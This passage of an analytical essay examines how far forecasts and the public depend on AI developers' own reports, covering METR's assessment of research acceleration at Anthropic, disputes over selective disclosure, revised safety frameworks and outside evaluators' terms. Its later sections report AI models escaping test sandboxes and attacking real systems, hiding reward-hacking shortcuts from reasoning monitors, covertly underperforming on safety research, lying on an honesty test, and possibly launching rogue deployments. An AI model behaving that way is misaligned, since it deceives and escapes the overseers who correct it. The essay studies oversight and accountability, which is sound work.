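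Forecasters lost that last question just as its answer was becoming interesting. Before the revision, OpenAI had reported in its system card for Deep Research that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross its high-risk threshold soon. The autonomy question could still be answered, but only because o3-mini had reached Medium before April. Nothing suggests that OpenAI had a forecasting survey in mind when it revised the framework, but even a revision made for good reasons can leave a forecasting question without an answer.

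A question can resolve No even though the event happened, because the developer reported it late. If a crossing is equally likely at any time in the year and the developer takes three months to publish, it will report any crossing after September too late for a deadline at the end of December. The 60% chance of a crossing then becomes a 45% chance of a report in time, even if the developer eventually reports everything.

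Developers can also keep a model internal. A question limited to released models would not count it, and if a question depends on a system card, the developer may never publish one. When METR studied Anthropic in 2026, it dated each model by when it became available to most employees, which put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

A company can also publish results from a different test than the one a forecasting question asks about. AI Digest had asked for the best score on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks. By spring 2025 nobody had published a Cybench score for o3, although OpenAI had reported that it scored 58% on an internal set of hacking exercises, up from 23% for o1. That improvement was relevant to the question but could not settle it. Results from outside evaluators can also go unnoticed. The US AI Safety Institute had measured o1 at 45% on Cybench, but AI Digest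 did not know this while the survey was open and told respondents that the record was 35%.

### Forecasts built on a company's own figures

Developers' reports also affect forecasts on questions that those reports will never resolve. OpenAI announced o3 while the AI Digest survey was open. The FrontierMath score it reported was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. People who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts. Epoch later tested the released model and did not get the same score.

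The figures that now matter most to forecasters concern how far AI is speeding up AI research, and almost all the evidence is inside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method:

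1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026.
2. It grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude model rated the result on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

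At the "leads" level, just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic classified no work as fully autonomous in August, and estimated that Claude led less than 1% of work in February.

Using Claude to rate Claude does not necessarily inflate the figure, since a model may rate harshly or generously. Anthropic also has reasons to want the figure high, to impress investors, and low, to avoid triggering its own safeguards. But outsiders cannot repeat the rating without the internal records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan for outside evaluators from several organisations to work inside the company and monitor these figures, which would help.

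The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan welcomes Anthropic's openness but objects to what people infer from the figure. He argues that delegating tasks to AI is several steps away from speeding up research. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but he thinks they ship products only moderately faster. Between tasks, people still do the work that nobody can specify well enough to hand over.

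### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR addressed the question of speed more directly in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with better access than any other outsider has described. The assessment drew on 11 weeks of work. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team examined performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

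Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main statistical analysis gave 1.9, but the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing as the cause. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

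Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had a *redaction right*, a contractual power to remove information from an outside evaluator's report, and used it on most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered, so readers at least know they are relying on METR's judgement.

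In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's report the single biggest source for a sharp change in their forecasts. They combined a doubling of the pace with the 80% share to estimate that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which matches 2 raised to the power 0.8. Three months earlier, the chance of such a figure by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They use that term for roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

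Their methods give somewhat different dates:

- The group's own model, adjusted to fit the 1.7 estimate, gives a median of February 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's graph of automation levels gives late 2027.
- Extending people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028, though the group warns that such reports may be too optimistic.

The first two dates both start from Anthropic's internal records, so an error or bias in those records could move both dates. The 1.7 multiplier is also uncertain. With METR's 80% share held fixed, the lowest and highest speeds that would not have surprised the team imply multipliers of about 1.2 and 2.4. METR's access still makes its estimate much better evidence than a company announcement.

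Self-reports deserve particular caution. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. In a separate survey by METR (2026), people who use AI tools reported a median gain of 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. In May, a review by METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and wording.

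Even an accurate productivity figure has to be converted into a pace of progress, and the conversion is disputed. Anthropic observed a fourfold productivity gain and said that doubling overall progress would require a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40 times. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that about 5 times would be enough, if "productivity" means how fast people get through their work. By Redwood's estimate, the gain Anthropic observed is nearly enough to double its pace.

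### Four sources, four answers

The answer to a forecasting question on whether AI had doubled Anthropic's rate of progress would have depended on the source used to resolve it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the definition in the company's framework. Progress must be, or look likely to become, twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase must be plausibly due to AI automating the research.

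In its public risk report in August, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. A question that used this report would have resolved No. The private version was less certain, with a central estimate just under 2 and a higher factor described as plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A question that used METR's review might have resolved as ambiguous.

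In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which implies that it had not yet met it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, read the same evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

The wording of the criteria matters as much as the source. If the criteria required AI alone to double the pace, the AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 would mean No. If they required a doubled pace that was plausibly due to AI, METR's estimate would point towards Yes.

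### Did Anthropic delay pretraining by six weeks?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for laws to slow AI development and described steps Anthropic had already taken. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quoted the passage on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of data. Anthropic had delayed this stage for its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January", mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

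A forecaster who wants to know whether this really happened might ask, "Will Anthropic delay pretraining by six weeks?" That question would be hard to resolve because the essay doesn't give the exact original or new date. The delay could be anywhere from less than five weeks (30 November to 1 January) to thirteen (1 November to 31 January). The original date exists only in Anthropic's plans, which may have been loose. The question also needs to say whether smaller trial runs count as pretraining. And since the essay came out on 30 November, nobody could know before January whether Anthropic would keep to the new date.

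The reason for the delay would be even harder to establish. A chip shortage could produce the same dates as a decision to improve security, and records are much better evidence of when a run started than of why.

News coverage doesn't remove the dependence on developers' own reports. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) and the TechCrunch report quoted in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (Slashdot, 2026) both cite Amodei's essay as the source for the delay, so together they are no stronger evidence of it than the essay alone.

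| Resolution source | What a Yes would establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay | Anthropic announced a delay | Already Yes, whatever happens in January |
| News reports | Journalists covered the announcement | No independent check |
| A later securities filing | Anthropic repeated the claim where a false statement could bring legal penalties | The filing may not mention the delay |
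| Release date of the next model | The model came out later than people expected | Training speed, testing and business plans also affect the date |
| Anthropic's figures on its computing use | Little computing went to pretraining in the period | Anthropic chooses how to classify each run |
| An evaluator working inside Anthropic | Someone with access to the records confirmed the dates | The evaluator may not check, or may not be free to publish |

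Anthropic could make the fifth option useful with fairly little work. It has already published how it divided its computing power during one week in July, and the same figures for each week from November to January would show whether a large run had started.

An outside evaluator is the strongest source. Amodei says such evaluators have begun work at Anthropic, which has said it will give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. A better question would therefore be: "By 30 June 2027, will an outside evaluator with access to Anthropic's dated internal records state publicly that the company began pretraining its next model at least 42 days later than it had previously planned?" The criteria would name the acceptable evaluators and define the smallest pretraining run that counts.

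Even this question's price could mislead readers about how likely it is that the delay was real. Suppose there is an 85% chance that it was real, and a 30% chance that an evaluator will publicly confirm it if so. If we ignore mistaken reports, the question should trade at about 26%, which would look like widespread disbelief in Amodei. A question that relied on the essay would trade near 100%, which would look like complete trust.

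The author could instead cancel the question unless an evaluator publishes a finding either way. This removes the effect of silence only if evaluators are equally likely to publish good and bad findings. If they publish 30% of confirmations and only 10% of contradictions, the price should be 0.255 ÷ (0.255 + 0.015), or 94%, which is higher than the underlying probability of 85%.

### Rules for better questions

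No wording can recover evidence that a developer never releases, but question writers can avoid some of these errors, at a price:

- Ask about the event and the report in separate questions. The gap between the two prices then shows how much forecasters expect to stay hidden. Someone still has to judge the event, perhaps a paid panel, and each question gets fewer forecasters. The two Metaculus questions on OpenAI's risk levels had only six and eight.
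- Name an outside resolution source and a fallback. This makes the answer less dependent on the developer, but the outsider may publish nothing, and a fallback to the developer's word brings the original problem back.
- Fix the version of the framework, and say who will translate if the developer changes its categories. An expert could then have tried to match OpenAI's new biological category to the old one. The cost is a subjective decision that some forecasters will dispute.
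- Set one deadline for the event and a later one for the evidence. An extra six months would catch many late reports, though traders' money stays tied up for longer and forecasters wait longer to learn from their mistakes.
- Specify the test, the number of attempts and the budget. AI Digest's rule of one attempt per problem settled the status of o3's 71.7% in advance. Strict rules will sometimes exclude a result that shows a real advance.
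- Say whether internal models count. Including them brings the question closer to the actual risk, but makes a No much weaker evidence, because outsiders may not know that the model exists.

For existing questions, the easiest remedy is to quote the probability together with the question's resolution criterion. For example, "Forecasters give a 31% chance that OpenAI will report a High rating by December" accurately describes the forecast, unlike "a 31% chance of a High-risk model".

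## Cases of selective disclosure, and of companies publishing evidence against themselves

Forecasters have to wait for a developer's report, but journalists, campaigners and former employees can look for what a developer has left out. Four disputes since 2023 have a fairly full public record, though each includes both settled facts and unresolved allegations.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power

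In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" on this work. It did not explain how it would calculate the 20% or report on its progress.

The public learned that something was wrong in May 2024, when the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left within days of each other and OpenAI disbanded the rest of the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to about six people familiar with the team, it never received close to 20% and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. These people spoke anonymously because they feared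 losing their jobs or their shares in the company. According to Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation, the team received 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. That summer, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its computing went to safety research. OpenAI replied that it would honour the pledge, NDTV (2024) reported, and Altman added that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

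The wording of the pledge and the closure of the team are settled. Claims about the share of computing the team actually received rest on anonymous sources, although these sources agree with one another and with Leike. OpenAI did not give the senators a figure.

Even exact figures might not settle whether OpenAI broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to deliver. The pledge also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total.

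Altman's version is easier to satisfy than the original. The original pledge was for controlling superintelligent systems, and the announcement listed work on misuse, disinformation and bias separately. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, so work outside the Superalignment team could count. But if all safety work counts, OpenAI could reach 20% without devoting any more to controlling superintelligent systems.

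### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Google promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to report publicly on those risks, and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in the assessment. On 25 March 2025 it let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free, without publishing any safety information about it. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, dates the model card to 16 April, 22 days later. The six-page card did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them, and it published a longer report in late June.

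Outsiders could see that the card was missing, and Fortune (2025) reported its absence on 9 April. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. The lawmakers also objected that Google would not confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had taken part.

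Google's explanation changed. In early April its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card because the release was "experimental". In August a spokesperson told Nolan that Google was keeping its Seoul commitments and that its models undergo checks "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", with Gemini 2.5 "no exception". Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after the March release. Anyone who read only the statement to Nolan could easily have assumed that AISI tested the model before its release.

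Nobody disputes the dates, but it is less clear that Google broke its word. The Seoul text set no deadline for public reports, so Google can argue that a card three weeks late still counted. The "experimental" label is a weaker excuse, since it doesn't make a model that anyone can use less risky. The case against Google is strongest on outside testing, because it had promised to explain the role of governments and for months did not answer reporters who asked. The lawmakers wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timetable for reports, and name its testers and the dates of their work.

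Other companies were also publishing less. Nolan notes that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's, and that OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model".

### xAI's launch of Grok 4 without a system card

xAI had also promised at Seoul to be open about its risk assessments. When it launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, Elon Musk described the model as "better than Ph.D. level" during an hour-long demonstration, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). The company published no system card.

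The missing report was also easy to notice. For *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) asked xAI whether a card existed and got no reply. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, wrote that the company had run "dangerous capability evals" but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's rival Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless".

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, six weeks after the launch. On a test of practical virology, Grok 4 scored 60% or 71%, depending on the version, against 22% for human experts. xAI called biology its area of highest concern and described filters that block detailed help with biological weapons. Customers had therefore been using the model for weeks before the public could read about its most worrying ability.

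The card confirms that xAI tested for dangerous capabilities, as Hendrycks had said. But xAI didn't date the tests or the filters, so readers can't tell whether the tests had been run or the filters were in place on 9 July. The card also gives a lying rate of 43% on MASK, the honesty test for which xAI set a limit of 50% that same month. A company that knows its score can choose a limit its model will meet, though there is no evidence that xAI chose 50% for that reason.

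### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it relied largely on OpenAI's own documents. OpenAI had promised, in a table in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), that a model rated High in cybersecurity would need strong safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", and the rule itself has no further condition. SB 53, the California law that makes such promises binding, had taken effect in January 2026.

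In the model's system card, OpenAI disclosed that it monitored internal use only after the fact, which would not be adequate for the report that such safeguards require. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken its own framework and may therefore have broken the law. OpenAI argued that the rule covered only models that also had "long-range autonomy". *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who was "confident in our compliance" and said that neither proxy tests nor OpenAI's experts had found such autonomy.

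The framework gives some support to each side. Two passages favour OpenAI. Next to the rule, OpenAI described the risk as hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and in another table it listed a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to such autonomy. But OpenAI also listed a model's lack of autonomy among the claims it might make to show that its safeguards were sufficient. That suggests it should have made that claim in a safeguards report, not used it as a reason to omit the report. The Midas Project's reading therefore seems more natural.

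The evidence about the model's autonomy was mixed. Irregular, an outside security company, found that the model solved none of the problems in one set of realistic multi-stage attacks. But OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in its own attack simulations, and US government testers saw the model keep making progress over tens of hours.

California's Attorney General would not tell Nolan whether the office was investigating, so the breach remains an allegation. In September the Midas Project made another allegation, that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

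California later sued OpenAI over a different matter, the break-in at Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it strictly controlled its tests while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. The allegation has not yet been proved.

### Changing the standard

A developer can also avoid breaking a rule by rewriting it. The new text is usually public, and a company that follows it can truthfully claim to comply.

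OpenAI (2023) called its original framework a "living document", so readers knew it might change. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced it with a version that differed in several ways.

| Subject | 2023 framework | 2025 framework | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Tracked | Left to other policies | Outside its definition of severe harm |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Under research | Much of the necessary information is classified |
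| Autonomy | One tracked category | Self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and self-replication under research | Its understanding of the last two risks was not mature enough |
| Risk levels | Low, Medium, High and Critical | High and Critical | The lower levels had no practical role |

OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic who compared the versions called the old approach to preventing misuse "deeply confused" and thought the new one had fixed it, so the revision did not simply weaken the framework.

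The 2025 text also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Outsiders would know that the standard had changed, but OpenAI would still assess the risk itself.

A revision is harder to trust when it follows a dispute. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions of the framework. Clearer wording would help with later models but would not show what the old wording required in February.

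OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, at which development must stop until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. After the Hugging Face break-in, critics told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to have reached that level already. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

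Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, removed a more basic promise, the commitment to pause. The earlier policy consisted of if-then commitments: if a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic would put a certain safeguard in place or pause. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher points out that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

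Karnofsky's reason was that the old policy created pressure to declare models incapable. A looser rule weakens that pressure, which should make Anthropic's reports about its own models more believable. But Anthropic also no longer has to pause when those reports are unfavorable. This trade-off would be easier if someone other than Anthropic decided when a model had crossed the threshold.

### Evidence that companies published against themselves

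Developers also publish results that embarrass them. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI reported that testers spent 1,375 hours trying to defeat one of its filters and found six methods that worked on every sample request. In August 2026, xAI revised its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) five days after its original date and listed four evaluations whose results it had corrected. The list did not include the old figures.

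Such admissions are most valuable when outsiders would not otherwise have learned of the problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks showed new kinds of failure during limited internal use. OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed these failures, so the company paused access to the model and built new tests. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering the failures because the model was used only internally.

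Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It called their behaviour misaligned but found no attempt by the models to conceal it.

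Outsiders might well have discovered these break-ins. By OpenAI's own account, Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. But a victim might not have traced an intrusion to Claude, and could not have known what instructions the models had or how they reasoned. Anthropic also made its disclosures soon after the Hugging Face case, when exposure must have seemed more likely. This timing fits Jung and Kwon's prediction that bad news from elsewhere leads to the disclosure of hidden results, but the Hugging Face case may simply have prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents.

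*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) admits that in one training run, Google accidentally exposed a model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Outsiders would almost certainly not have found this, because anyone reading the model's reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts and might have thought its behaviour had improved. The disclosure did help Google, since it supports the company's policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning.

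In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI admitted that GPT-6 Astra, which customers could already use, did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research, and about 16% when it framed the work as capabilities research. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI thought Astra would arguably have been right to refuse many of the tasks openly.

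Outside researchers could have run a similar comparison, but they would have needed about 490 test items under each framing, assuming the items were independent, for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. They could not have learned that the gap had grown during training, or that OpenAI's own monitors mostly missed the behaviour. OpenAI published the finding about two months after releasing Astra, too late for customers deciding whether to use the model at launch. Only OpenAI's records could show when it first knew of the finding.

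A company has little reason to invent a failure, so these admissions are good evidence of the problems they describe. They are much weaker evidence that the company discloses everything. A developer with ten bad results could earn a reputation for candour by publishing three, and it might choose problems it had already fixed.

### Why the known cases cannot give a rate

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often developers conceal evidence, because successful concealments are never counted. Four known cases would imply about eight in total if outsiders discover half of all concealments, or 80 if they discover one in 20, and nobody can tell from the cases which figure is closer.

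Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, taking another, and counting the marked fish in it. The same method could estimate the total number of concealments, including those nobody has discovered. If journalists had found ten and whistleblowers eight, with four on both lists, the estimate would be 10 × 8 ÷ 4, or 20. But the method assumes that the two searches are independent, and whistleblowers often talk to journalists, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The method also misses any concealment that neither group could find.

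The known cases are probably unrepresentative as well. Critics of Google and xAI could see that a document was missing, and the Midas Project could quote OpenAI's own system card. Only the dispute over the 20% pledge depended on insiders. If a company publishes a system card on time that looks thorough but omits its worst result, outsiders will see no obvious gap. Turner and colleagues found omissions like this in antidepressant research only because the FDA held a fuller record.

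Counting cases would also penalise openness. OpenAI attracts many complaints partly because it publishes a detailed framework and long system cards, which critics can compare. An increase in cases over time would be hard to interpret, since SB 53 and groups such as the Midas Project have given people more reason to look for them.

To estimate how often AI developers' compliance claims are false, someone would have to check a random sample of them against the developers' internal records. Engineering colleges did the equivalent for pollution readings in Gujarat. If an inspector checked 50 randomly chosen claims and found none false, the inspector could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 6%.

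## What outside evaluators have been allowed to see and publish

Outside evaluators come closest to checking developers' claims against internal records, because developers show them models, test results and documents that the public never sees. The two sides negotiate the terms beforehand, including how much of its findings the evaluator may publish.

Until recently, evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A company may use a model internally long before selling it, so the model could do harm before any outsider tests it. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as how staff respond to worrying behaviour, which evaluators cannot learn about from the model alone. Models may also notice that they are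 being tested. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and would gain from deeper engagements, but the Hugging Face break-in supports its argument, because the problem arose much earlier in development than a final test would have covered.

### Approval before publication

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with evaluators. Under one excerpt, evaluators could publish non-commercial research based on their work only after OpenAI had approved the text in writing. OpenAI said it reviewed texts for confidentiality and accuracy. Its agreements defined confidential information to include the output of any model not available to the public, the evaluator's own work, and "the terms and conditions of this Agreement". An evaluator under all these terms would have needed OpenAI's permission to tell readers what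 it had agreed to.

If an evaluator found a fault so serious that OpenAI cancelled the release, the rule about unreleased models would keep the finding confidential unless OpenAI approved its publication. The terms in another excerpt ended most confidentiality after two years, but not for trade secrets.

OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that evaluators could publish without approval if they ran their own tests on the released model. Results from before the release needed approval, and OpenAI had the final say on what went into its system cards. An evaluator could therefore repeat its tests after the release and publish those results, but too late to affect the decision to release the model.

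Evaluators under these restrictions had better access than the public. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave evaluators early versions of the model and some of its own test results. Those testing for biological and hacking risks could use versions without the usual safeguards, and several organisations could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI offered to pay all its evaluators, though some declined, and said payment never depended on the results.

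METR worked under similar terms when it reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Before releasing the model in 2025, OpenAI had trained a copy to be more dangerous, to estimate what a malicious user could do. METR reviewed the method rather than repeating the experiments. OpenAI showed METR a draft paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on another model, o4-mini.

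OpenAI also limited the scope to suggestions for better tests of catastrophic risks that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release its weights, so a reader who knew only that METR had reviewed the tests might think it had approved much more than it did.

METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counted eight as implemented and judged that OpenAI had only partly addressed its request for clear criteria for deciding that a model has reached the High level. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

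The nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval for its text. METR says this did not change its conclusions but led to one material edit. Its discussion of the missing criteria had mentioned differences between the draft and published versions of the paper, and OpenAI asked METR to remove the mention because it considers drafts confidential. METR could still publish its criticism, but without some of the detail behind it. Readers know about the edit only because METR described it in a footnote, which OpenAI also had the right to review. METR's report on GPT-5 went through a similar process, again with no change to its conclusions.

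In 2026 METR publicly disagreed with parts of Anthropic's risk reports. Its assessment of the company's research was heavily redacted, but METR could still say where the redactions mattered.

### A report that no company could veto

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to terms that gave METR more editorial freedom. The pilot assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

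Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the company was progressing. METR assessed the companies' internal use of AI during a fixed period, from 16 February to 16 March, so the timing did not depend on a product launch. The work then went through four steps:

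1. METR wrote a private report for each company.
2. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish.
3. METR wrote the public report.
4. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft for notice, not approval. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. No company had the right to approve or change that conclusion.

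The companies could still affect the evidence that readers saw. Each could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself, and METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR states in the report that, apart from the redactions it notes, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions, but it acknowledges that "a number of interesting pieces of color" supporting its main claims were removed without a note. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about what was important.

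METR says it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

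Avoiding comparisons hurts readers more than leaving out a weak and marginal claim, which is ordinary editing. Without comparisons, readers cannot tell whether a problem is equally serious at all four companies or much worse at one. The company with the worst practices benefits most from that omission. METR stands by its conclusions and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the evaluator and the public.

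### How silent exit biases what readers see

METR also let any company leave the pilot without public notice until the company approved the publication of its non-public information. METR prepared its private report before that approval was due, so a company could read METR's findings about itself before deciding whether to stay.

Suppose ten companies join a pilot on these terms, and the evaluator finds serious problems at five of them. If two of those five leave, the public report will cover eight companies, three of which have serious problems. Readers will see a rate of 38% when the true rate is 50%, even though every statement in the report is accurate.

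If departures were public, readers could treat them as a warning, much as Grossman's buyers treat a seller's silence. But readers can't distinguish a company that left without announcing it from one that never joined. Companies may also leave for harmless reasons, such as a staff shortage, and the bias would be smaller if most departures were harmless.

A company's option to withdraw can affect a report even if no company uses it. An evaluator that fights hard over one redaction risks losing everything the company has contributed, and the company knows this. But without that option, METR might have had fewer participants or less access to them. A future evaluator could keep the option and remove much of the bias by naming the participants before testing starts, though some companies might then refuse to join.

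### OpenAI's embedded assessors

By September 2026 the debate had moved to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company for weeks or months. Anthropic promised to give them employee-level access, and on 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Later that month OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin 2026) reports that these include time for OpenAI to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This is reasonable for a security flaw, but it also means the public may learn of a problem late.

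On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations with different tasks:

- Apollo Research is to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
- METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far. It can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.
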